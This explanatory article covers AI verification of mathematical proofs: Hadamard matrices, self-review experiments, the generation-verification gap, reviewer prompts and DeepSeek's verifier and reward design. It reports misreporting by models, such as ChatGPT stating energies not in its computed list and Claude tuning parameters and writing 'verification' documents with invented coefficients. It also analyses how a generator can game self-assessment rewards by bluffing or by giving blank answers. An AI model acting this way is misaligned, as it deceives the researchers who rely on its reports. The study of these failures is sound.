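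The calculation doesn't explain why the map works, as the mathematician Akhil Mathew, whom Alpöge credits with suggesting the problem, complained to Fortune (2026). Two days after the announcement, Terence Tao published an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. A typical cubic polynomial has three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one, and the map is essentially this multiplication. Tao also points out that the cancellation looks unlikely, since 1,299 coefficients of the determinant would have to vanish for a general map of degree seven. The formula in the post actually gives 1,329, an error that is easy to find by calculation and harmless because the argument depends only on the number being large.

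The second result concerns Hadamard matrices, square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their positions. The smallest interesting example has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). For a matrix H of order n, meaning it has n rows, the definition is equivalent to HHᵀ = nI, where Hᵀ is H with rows and columns exchanged, and nI has n on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Mathematicians conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order divisible by 4. For about twenty years, 668 was the smallest of these orders with no known example.

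On August 12, 2026, Alpöge, Voinov and Reynolds-Haertle, assisted by Claude, announced Hadamard matrices for order 668 and the other eleven open orders below 2,000. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026), in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, report that the announcement consisted of a string of signs and a short program to assemble them, with no account of how the matrices were found. Checking the matrices does not require that account. Order 668 has 222,778 pairs of rows, and a laptop can easily compare them all with about 149 million multiplications of 1s and −1s. Egan and colleagues verified the matrices and then worked out their structure. The matrix of order 668 consists of four blocks of width 166, repeated in a fixed pattern with a border of width 4.

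The arithmetic has to be exact. Eliahou (2025), in *A 64-modular Hadamard matrix of order 668*, had already built a grid of that size that satisfies the equation if only remainders after division by 64 are compared. A checker working modulo 64 would have accepted it as a true Hadamard matrix. Any modulus above 668 would also work, because the dot product of two rows always lies between −668 and 668, and the only multiple of the modulus in that range is 0.

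Each calculation proves only its own claim. Gao notes that the Jacobian conjecture is still open in two dimensions. Egan and colleagues list 95 orders up to 10,000 with no known Hadamard matrix, starting at 2,396, and no finite number of matrices can prove a conjecture about infinitely many orders. The research group Epoch AI keeps a collection of open problems, which included order 668, and each comes with a program that checks proposed solutions. In *About FrontierMath*, the group acknowledges that requiring such a program favors concrete objects and algorithms and excludes very many important questions. It adds that AI may be especially good at the remaining kind of problem.

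### When models run the tests

Most of these tests are easy to automate, so researchers have built systems in which a model checks its answers by calculation. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), released in November, describes a system that checks in two directions. Working backward, the model tests the final answer against the conditions in the problem, for example by substituting it into an equation. Working forward, it lists the main claims in the solution and checks them in order, then asks whether the solution answers the whole question. For both checks, the model can use SymPy for algebra and Z3, a program that tests whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, but it makes the final judgment itself. The system accepts an answer only if it passes both checks, and if the model changes its answer, earlier passes no longer count.

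The researchers tried this on 170 contest problems with seven model settings. The figures are percentages of correct final answers.

| Setting | First answer | Backward only | Forward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven | 45.6 | 54.4 | 61.4 | 65.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, thinking off | 22.9 | 29.4 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, thinking off | 38.8 | 57.1 | 69.4 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, thinking on | 88.8 | 89.4 | 86.5 | 88.8 |

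With both forward and backward checks on, the system corrected 261 wrong answers and changed 22 right ones to wrong. Backward checks accounted for most of the combined system's net gain, but they always ran first, so they could catch the easy errors before the forward checks ran. The best existing method that Zou and colleagues tested averaged 52.2%.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with checking. With thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4 Flash scored 44.1% on its own and 71.2% with BiVerify. With thinking mode on, it scored 88.8% on its own, and adding BiVerify didn't improve the score. A model that answers without thinking first gains from any second attempt, and the study didn't give each method the same amount of computation. It also graded final answers, so it doesn't show how well the system would check a proof.

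*Grading the Graders* (2026) describes an agent that split problems into parts, solved them, and checked the pieces with SymPy, but did worse than the same kind of language model working alone. The agent solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 every time. The checking program had passed all 42 of its own test cases. Most of the variation in the agent's scores came from how the model divided up the problems, and a correct calculation doesn't help if the subproblem is wrong. The checks did catch a real error in one case, where the model had given a discriminant as 16m + 12 instead of 8m − 4. Substituting m = 0 is enough to show the difference, since it gives 12 for the first expression and −4 for the second.

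Research derivations give a model more chances to make mistakes. In *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model*, Pozsgay and Vona (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and 5.4 Pro to solve three spin chain models that had no published solutions. Spin chains are rows of interacting quantum magnets. ChatGPT eventually solved all three, but the physicists had to point out mistakes along the way. It put an extra minus sign in an equation, wrote momenta in the wrong order, and extended a formula from two particles to any number without checking that the method still applied. Some intermediate formulas were wrong even though the final ones were right.

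These solutions predict the energies of the chain. For a short chain, a computer can also find the energies directly from the matrix that defines the model, without using the derivation. Wrong equations almost always give wrong energies, so comparing a few values is usually enough. Pozsgay and Vona told ChatGPT to make this comparison, and it wrote and ran the scripts, but in some runs it reported energies that were not in the computed list. In their experience, this happened only when the derivation contained a mistake that comparing with the true energies would have revealed. After finding the invented energies, they computed the true ones with a separate program every time. Schwartz had similar trouble with Claude, which adjusted parameters until plots matched and wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper.

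## Asking a model to review its own proof

In self-review, a model with no outside information judges a proof that it or another copy of it wrote. In the simplest version, the model writes a proof, rereads it for mistakes, and revises it if it finds any.

When a model reviews its own proof, it may miss a mistake in the first draft or object to a step that was correct. The revision may then leave the original mistake in place, add a new one, or damage a correct proof. For example, n² + n is even for every integer n because it equals n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive integers is always even. The model might wrongly object that this proof ignores negative numbers, then revise it to begin with "let n be a positive integer". The revised proof would leave out zero and the negative integers, which the original covered.

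### Early experiments

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again in light of the review. They ran up to two rounds of review and never told the model whether it was right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, all four models gave fewer correct answers after reviewing their work.

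| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 answered a sample of 200 questions, so it went from 191 right answers to 183 and then 178.

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, but Huang and colleagues found that those experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The model therefore revised only wrong answers and had no chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key, but this method works only when the correct answer is already known.

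Rewording the review prompt reduced the losses a little, but no prompt improved accuracy on these problems. With the gentlest of three prompts, GPT-4-Turbo got one fewer question in 200 right after the first round of review, and Llama 2's accuracy fell to 58% instead of 43.5%.

A model that is usually right also has more to lose from revising. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

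change = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate,

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a review fixes 35% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% gains 17.5 − 1 = 16.5 percentage points. A model that starts at 95% gains 1.75 and loses 1.9, so it ends up slightly worse.

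Zhang's tests of 29 open models show that self-review can raise or lower accuracy. On GSM8K, the small model Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 wrong answers and changed 44 right ones to wrong, which raised its accuracy from 17.4% to 43%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220 right answers out of 1,319, then corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong.

### What newer models do

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and often check it as they go. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These phrases appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

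Models usually keep their answer when they recheck it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, marked every answer in the working of eight reasoning models on mathematics problems. When a model kept going after reaching an answer, it confirmed that answer more than 90% of the time, and it changed a wrong answer to a right one in usually less than 2% of cases. The working after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

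Asking a model to review its work in a separate step may add very little. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B got 783 of 1,000 mathematics questions right, and 788 after reviewing its answers.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on a task where answers are easy to check. In a satisfiability problem, the model chooses true or false for each variable so that every condition on a list holds, and it can test an answer by going down the list. Reviewing raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and neither model changed a right answer to a wrong one. By contrast, on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from wrong to right on 10.6% of the questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%.

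A second review can undo some of the first one's gains. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests models' judgment at turning points in research projects. Across five recent models, the first review fixed 422 answers and spoiled 302, and the second fixed 264 and spoiled 305. Average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 44%, then fell to 42.3%.

So self-review is less harmful than it was in 2023, but these experiments graded answers, not proofs. Checking a hard informal proof is probably more like the exam questions than the satisfiability problems, because no short list of conditions determines whether a step is valid.

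### The generation-verification gap

A review can only help if it tells good proofs from bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap, which is how much better the results become when a verifier selects among a generator's outputs. For a generator f and a verifier g,

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

Here J(f) is the average quality of the generator's outputs, which for proofs can be the share that are correct. The verifier gives each output a score, û_g, and the function w turns the score into a weight. The first term is the average quality after this reweighting. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, accepted proofs have weight 1 and rejected proofs have 0. The gap is then the share of accepted proofs that are correct, minus the share of all proofs that are correct.

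Suppose a model writes 100 proofs of the same theorem, of which 40 are correct. The table shows what four imaginary verifiers would achieve.

| Verifier | Correct proofs accepted (of 40) | Wrong proofs accepted (of 60) | Correct share of accepted proofs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 36 | 12 | 75% | +35 points |
| Lenient | 38 | 54 | 41.3% | +1.3 points |
| Random | 36 | 54 | 40% | 0 |
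| Misled | 28 | 48 | 36.8% | −3.2 points |

The lenient verifier accepts more correct proofs than the careful one, but it is almost useless because it also accepts nearly all the incorrect ones.

To see when the gap is zero or negative, let a be the share of proofs that are correct, T the share of correct proofs that the verifier accepts, and F the share of wrong proofs that it accepts. Then

gap = a(1 − a)(T − F) / (aT + (1 − a)F).

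The denominator is the share of all proofs accepted, which is positive unless the verifier rejects everything. If some proofs are correct and others wrong, the sign therefore depends only on T − F. The gap is zero if the verifier accepts the same share of correct and wrong proofs, and negative if it accepts a larger share of the wrong ones. A negative gap can occur when the verifier shares a misconception with the generator, and so accepts proofs that use a false lemma and rejects proofs that avoid it.

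The gap is also zero if all the proofs are correct or all are wrong, since choosing among them can't change the result. When the generator can't prove a theorem, a verifier can still usefully reject every attempt, but the gap doesn't measure this.

Song and colleagues found gaps of zero or below for the smallest models on mathematics problems. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point even for large models, probably because a model that lacks the fact needed to answer a question can't check the answer either. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, where checking a grid should be much easier than filling it in, only the largest models gained. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points, while the 7B version had a gap of about zero.

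The study also paired different models as generator and verifier. With the same verifier, the gap shrank as the generator got stronger, because its mistakes became harder to detect. The models were from 2024 or earlier and had not received the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Why authors miss their own errors

If a model reviews its proof in the same session, its original reasoning is still in its context. The proof might contain the line "by symmetry, the other case is the same" because the model decided this early in its working. When the model rereads that line, it also sees the earlier decision and may treat it as support.

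Models can miss errors that they know how to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how often models correct the same kinds of error in their own output and in text from someone else. They corrected errors in their own output much less often, a "blind spot" that averaged 64.5%. On grade-school problems, errors from outside triggered 179.5% more words and phrases that signal a correction. When such a phrase was inserted into their own output, models corrected more of their errors, so a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the blind spot.

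A model reviewing its own work has the same tendencies that produced the original reasoning, even if that reasoning is hidden. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on wrong answers to questions about medical images, presented in a fresh context without naming the model that wrote them. The models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis controlled for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was.

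Shared habits also make repeated self-review less informative. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) tests models on 300 proof tasks from recent research in theoretical computer science. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its repeated judgments were unanimous in 93.4% of cases. The researchers found the model to be a poor judge of its own work, so this unanimity is weak evidence that the proofs were correct.

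Model reviewers also lean towards accepting a proof, whoever wrote it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happened with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In one case, the proof combined two inequalities in an invalid way, and the reviewer repeated the argument and approved it. In another, the proof left out an essential justification, and the reviewer made one up instead of reporting the gap.

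This bias doesn't affect every kind of review. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) offered models corrections to their own drafts after a program had confirmed that the corrections met the instructions. The models showed little or no preference for what they had written. Self-preference is clearest when a model judges the quality of free-form text, and reviewing an informal proof is closer to that than to revising text to meet instructions that a program can check.

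### A fresh context or a different model

Two remedies, a fresh context and a different model, are easy to confuse. A fresh context is a new session that contains the problem and the proof but not the reasoning that produced the proof, and the reviewer can be the same model. A different model has other weights and often other training, so it may notice different things. Sending a proof to another company's model usually changes both the context and the model, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

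Early versions of QED missed subtle flaws even when the same model checked the proof in a separate session with a fresh context.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested the effects of a fresh session and a second model separately, using code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A single model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 30 pieces of work, which contained 150 planted errors. On a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, reviewing in a fresh session scored 28.6% and reviewing in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not a significant difference. Two fresh-session reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a GPT-5.4 review raised this to 56.7%.

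Part of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original author.

Lu and colleagues compared self-review with review by other models, using 37 models from seven families and nine sets of problems. They calculated the "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. On average across the 21 post-trained models, the gain was smallest for self-review, somewhat larger for review by a model from the same family, and largest for review by a model from another family. With Qwen3 and DeepSeek, self-review produced almost no gain.

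Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were not better at reviewing their own answers. As accuracy rose, models accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or by models in the same family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Post-training raised the Qwen3 models' problem-solving accuracy by 35.4% on average, but it also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Reviewers were less likely to accept wrong answers when their own solutions looked less like those of the model that wrote the answer. The study used problems such as Sudoku and contest mathematics, so the size of the effect may differ for proofs.

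The results for proofs are mostly similar. When Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge one another's contest proofs, accuracy was lowest, at 76.9%, when o3 judged its own. Pairings of two different models ranged from 79.1% to 91.6%. On the research problems in *TCS-BENCH*, reviews by another model would rank a randomly chosen correct proof above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 85% to 90% of the time.

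*TCS-BENCH* turns this into a rule for choosing between two models' proofs. The second model writes eight critiques of the first model's proof. If it judges the proof correct in more than half of them, the system submits that proof. Otherwise, the system submits the second model's own proof. This system solved 213 of the 300 tasks (71%), the best result on the test.

In a counterexample from QED, GPT-5.5 checked proofs written by GPT-5.5, and all 17 proofs it accepted satisfied the experts. The verifier worked in a fresh context and followed QED's staged procedure. An and colleagues did not test other verifier models on those proofs with the same procedure, so it is unclear whether a different model would have done better or worse.

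A model can also fail badly when it reviews a different model's proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 judged 48 proofs that the weaker model GPT-OSS wrote for two hard olympiad problems. Every proof had a critical error, but GPT-5 accepted seven, so its accuracy was 85% even though every proof it accepted was wrong.

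A reviewer that is allowed to rewrite an answer as well as judge it can also do worse than it would have alone. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Qwen3-8B had correctly answered 254 questions that another small model, Ministral-8B, got wrong. Qwen3-8B kept 253 of those answers when it reviewed its own work, but gave the right answer to only 157 of the questions when it reviewed Ministral-8B's wrong answers. Its total fell from 783 out of 1,000 when working alone to 743 when reviewing Ministral-8B's work. Asking the reviewer for specific objections, and leaving the proof unchanged until someone has examined them, avoids some of this risk.

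### What to ask the reviewer

The reviewing prompt affects which mistakes a verifier makes. Naik and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. They gave each model three prompts: an open-ended request to judge the proof, a strict step-by-step procedure, and a scoring guide. With the strict procedure, most models accepted almost no incorrect proofs but rejected many correct ones. The procedure lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by as much as 27.3% when correct and incorrect proofs were given equal weight. Naik and colleagues suspect that checking step by step makes a model object to gaps that the proof fills later.

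The smaller models' main weakness was accepting wrong proofs. Their false-accept rate was 13.3 points higher on average than that of the two leading models, while their false-reject rate was only 1.1 points higher. To test whether the smaller models could find the errors at all, the researchers had Claude Code, a coding agent, develop prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of these prompts are below.

| Prompt | What it asks for | Effect on GPT-OSS-120B |
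|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Analyze the proof and give a verdict | The most false accepts of all the prompts |
| First error | Read from the start and stop at the first wrong or unjustified step | Fewer false accepts than the plain request |
| Competition coordinator | Give full marks only if every step is justified and no case is missing | Fewer false accepts than the plain request |
| Extreme skeptic | Assume the proof is wrong and reject it if any doubt remains | Few false accepts, but more false rejects |
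| False lemma | Look for a counterexample to every stated lemma | Very few false rejects, but many missed errors |

A reviewer can reject a wrong proof without finding its error, so Naik and colleagues also checked whether the reviewer had identified the right fault in 140 wrong proofs. The extreme skeptic found it in 108. At least one of the 12 prompts led the model to the real error in all but three.

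One prompt asks the reviewer to repair the proof and then reject it if it needed substantial repairs. This uses the reviewer's habit of filling gaps by requiring it to report what it filled in.

The error-finding prompts led the model to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so the researchers later softened some of them. In the revised skeptic prompt, they told the model to look for serious flaws but accept small gaps that a reasonable mathematician could fill. In the revised first-error prompt, they told it to ignore minor notation problems. For research proofs, a reviewer might also list small gaps separately, since a gap that is trivial in a contest may matter to someone who wants to reuse the argument.

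Pressing a model to change its answer can make it less accurate. Zhang tested five revision instructions on 11 models answering yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, but a neutral one lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch answers made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Telling a model to look hard for an error is therefore safer than telling it to change its conclusion.

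Models also differ in how strict they are. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected many valid proofs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to accept wrong ones. On 31 problems used to test both proof-writing and judging, models that wrote better proofs were usually better at rejecting wrong ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). Proof-writing was only weakly related to overall judging (0.21), partly because strict models lost points for rejecting correct proofs. A skeptical prompt may therefore help a lenient model but make a strict one worse.

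How strict a review prompt should be depends on what share of the proofs is likely to be correct. Suppose a lenient prompt accepts 95% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones, while a strict prompt accepts 63% and 5%. Among 1,000 attempts at hard problems, of which 100 are correct, the lenient prompt accepts 95 correct proofs and 270 wrong ones. The strict prompt accepts 63 correct and 45 wrong, so a human has far fewer to sort through. If 900 of the 1,000 proofs are correct, the strict prompt rejects 333 correct proofs instead of 45 and accepts only 25 fewer wrong ones.

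## Training a model to find errors in proofs

Training can change which errors a verifier detects, whereas changing its prompt makes it stricter or more lenient. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which each update makes the model's better-rewarded responses more likely. Setting the reward is the hard part, because it requires establishing which proofs are correct and which reported errors are real.

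Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025. It is a useful example because they published its rewards, prompts and grading rules.

### Scoring proofs

The team collected 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website's contest archive and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs for them. That model tended to write short proofs with many errors, so the team told it to revise them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0.

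Under the rules, a proof also cannot get full marks if it relies on a result from a paper without proving that result. This stops a model from getting credit for an invented lemma. This requirement suits contest problems, but almost every research paper would fail it.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis, and gives a score of its own. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

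1 − |s′ − s|,

so a verifier that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof still earns 0.5. A response in the wrong format earns nothing.

### Invented faults and meta-verification

A verifier can earn this reward without finding the real error. Suppose the experts gave a score of 0 to the earlier "proof" that p² − 1 is a multiple of 8 for every prime p, which wrongly assumes that every prime is odd. A verifier that also gave the proof 0 would earn the full reward, even if its only objection was the false claim that two consecutive even numbers need not include a multiple of 4.

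Strong models sometimes reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the wrong proofs. When its explanation also had to agree with the experts' analysis, its score fell to 55.1%. The average drop across 11 models and settings was 12.3 percentage points.

DeepSeek's remedy was meta-verification, which means checking whether the faults a verifier reports are real. Experts scored a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported faults are imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all the faults are real, the wording is accurate, and the final score fits the faults. The verifier's new reward is its old reward multiplied by this quality score.

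| Verifier's report | Old reward | Quality score | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0, with a real fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score 0, with one real fault and one invented fault | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score 0, with only an invented fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score 1, with no faults | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The quality score in the last row follows DeepSeek's instructions to the meta-verifier, which are to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Here the experts' score still brings the reward down to 0.

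After this training, the average quality score for the verifier's analyses of held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its own scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The 0.96 is the meta-verifier's score, which the verifier had just been trained to raise, so mathematicians might rate the analyses lower.

*AdvancedMathBench*, from a second team, tested the idea and did find better verdicts. The starting model caught 51.6% of wrong proofs. Rewarding only the verdict raised this to 67.3%, and rewarding the explanation as well raised it to 72.1%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference between the two rewards is fewer than five proofs. The paper's meta-verifier could also read an expert's analysis of each proof, which let it penalize missed errors as well as invented ones.

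Both versions also made the verifier reject more correct proofs. The share it accepted fell from 76.1% to about 66%, then to 56.8% when more expert-labeled proofs, most of them wrong, were added. The team then had models repair wrong proofs by following the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs as correct examples. After that, the verifier accepted 81.4% of correct proofs and caught 77% of wrong ones.

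### Rewarding honest self-assessment

DeepSeek used its verifier to train a generator. In early tests, when the generator wrote a proof and judged it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. The team therefore made the generator add a self-assessment to every proof and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

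The proof score is the verifier's score, s. The self-assessment score is (1 − |s′ − s|) times the meta-verifier's quality score for the assessment, where s′ is now the score the generator gave its own proof. These scores give the following rewards.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claims the proof is correct | 0 |
| 0 | Says it is wrong and names a real error | 0.24 |
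| 0 | Says it is wrong but names an imaginary error | 0 |
| 0.5 | Claims the proof is correct | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Names the minor errors correctly | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 1 | Says it is wrong and names an imaginary error | 0.76 |
| 1 | Says it is correct | 1 |

The generator earns a higher reward for admitting a real error than for bluffing, and a much higher one for fixing it. If it finds a mistake before it finishes, repairing the proof can raise its reward from 0.24 to 1, which encourages it to check its work while it can still change it. The prompt also includes a threat: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

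The weight on self-assessment has to stay fairly small, because the generator could also earn 0.24 by submitting a blank page and marking it wrong. If a serious attempt has probability p of being correct and the generator always claims success, its average reward is p, so the blank page scores higher whenever p is below 0.24. With equal weights, the blank page would score higher whenever p is below 0.5. *$V_1$* (2026), which trains a model to write and judge computer programs, warns that the generator can similarly collapse into writing empty or obviously wrong programs because they are easy to judge.

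The reward doesn't always favor caution. Suppose a generator estimates a 40% chance that its proof is correct and a 60% chance that it is fatally flawed. If the proof is flawed, the generator has a 50% chance of identifying a real error. Calling the proof correct gives an average self-assessment score of 0.4, while calling it wrong gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A generator may therefore score higher by calling a proof correct when the proof is probably flawed but the error is hard to find.

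Honesty can also lower the generator's reward when the verifier is mistaken. If the verifier misses an error in a proof, it scores the proof 1. A generator that reports the error then gets 0.76, while one that doesn't report it gets 1, whether or not it detected the error.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used most of DeepSeek's reward design to train NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs, but removed the reward for honest self-assessment by changing the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0. Their system used separate reviews to judge its proofs and still reached the gold-medal score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A system can evidently write strong proofs without being rewarded for honest self-assessment, though that reward may make a model's claims about its own work more reliable.

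### Labeling proofs without human graders

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. Expert grading was slow, so Shao and colleagues automated it:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes m separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm its findings.
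3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed problem, the label is 1.
5. In the remaining cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

For example, let n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2. Suppose two analyses score a proof 0, one scores it 0.5, and five find nothing wrong. If at least three of the five checks confirm each of the two analyses that gave a 0, the label is 0. If only one of those two is confirmed, the proof is discarded or goes to an expert. If none of the three analyses that found errors is confirmed, the label is 1.

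In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely. The team reports that its labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but gives no figure.

A flawed proof can receive a label of 1, meaning correct, in two ways. All n analyses may miss the error, which leaves the meta-verifier with nothing to check, or the verifier may find the error and the meta-verifier may wrongly dismiss it. Suppose both models accept the false claim that every continuous function on the open interval (0, 1) has a maximum. A proof that uses this claim would enter the training data as correct. Training would then reward the next verifier for accepting the proof, and could reward the next generator for writing something similar.

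Running more analyses helps only if the verifier detects the error some of the time, even if only one time in ten. Using a different model as meta-verifier might help with errors that the verifier never detects, but DeepSeek trained a single model to do both jobs.

Both models can also mistake a valid step for an error. They will then label a correct proof as flawed, and the next verifier will learn to reject it.

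### Scores from experts and scores from the model

DeepSeek published some results that experts had graded and others that its own verifier had graded.

| Test | Grader | Result for DeepSeekMath-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved, 83.3% of points |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved and 1 partly solved, 73.8% of points |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest | Experts | 11 of 12 solved, 118 of 120 points |
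| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Experts | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, close to it on the advanced half |
| 91 problems at the level of China's high school league | Its own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| 31 problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist | Its own verifier | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs up to seven times |

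The first two results were at gold-medal level, and the highest human score on that Putnam was 90. They were strong results for late 2025, though AI systems have since moved on to open research problems. They also took a lot of computing. For each contest problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 of its reviews. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it usually identified the real faults in its proof, which suggests that the self-assessment training worked.

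The results from DeepSeek's own verifier are weaker evidence. DeepSeek had trained the generator to score well with that verifier, so comparing it with GPT-5 on the verifier's scores favors DeepSeek's model. On the shortlist problems, the verifier gave higher scores to the proofs the generator rated highest than to the generator's average proof. This shows that the generator had learned to predict the verifier's scores, but the two could still make the same mistakes.

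Scores from other models can be too generous as well. In the 2026 IMO, official graders gave the NVIDIA system 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Its own verifiers had estimated about 32. Moshkov and colleagues later had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade the same proofs, and this jury also gave them about 32. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. The team attributes the difference to "a shared blind spot in model-based verification", which here affected models from four companies.

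### Cheaper labels

DeepSeek needed experts to get started, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, got most of their labels from other models and had people spot-check them. DeepSeek-R1 judged each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash judged it once each. The team kept a proof only if all five judgments agreed.

To get varied errors, the researchers generated proofs in several ways. In one method, they hid key steps of a correct proof and asked a model to fill them in, which produced small gaps like those in human work. They grouped the proofs by problem source, method and model, and people checked a sample from each group. Of 30 groups, 12 failed because the models' unanimous verdicts did not match the human verdicts often enough. In the groups that passed, the models' and human verdicts agreed 94.3% of the time on average. The spot checks took less than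 100 hours, whereas the team estimates that labeling all 20,904 training examples by hand would have taken at least 1,200.

The verifier earned a reward only for a correct verdict, with no meta-verification. On 238 proofs labeled by people, the 32-billion-parameter version improved from 72.5% to 82.4% accuracy. Calling every proof correct would have scored 59%. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 71.6% to 76.8%, and caught about 57% of the wrong proofs, up from 44%. These figures imply that it accepted about 90% of the correct proofs both before and after training, so almost all of its gain came from catching more wrong proofs.

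Rewarding only the verdict made training unstable. A random guess is right about half the time, so the model sometimes got a reward for a review full of repeated phrases or loops. Once such reviews appeared, the model often degenerated badly within 5 to 10 training steps. Yang and colleagues added another model to detect garbled writing and withheld the reward from the reviews it flagged.

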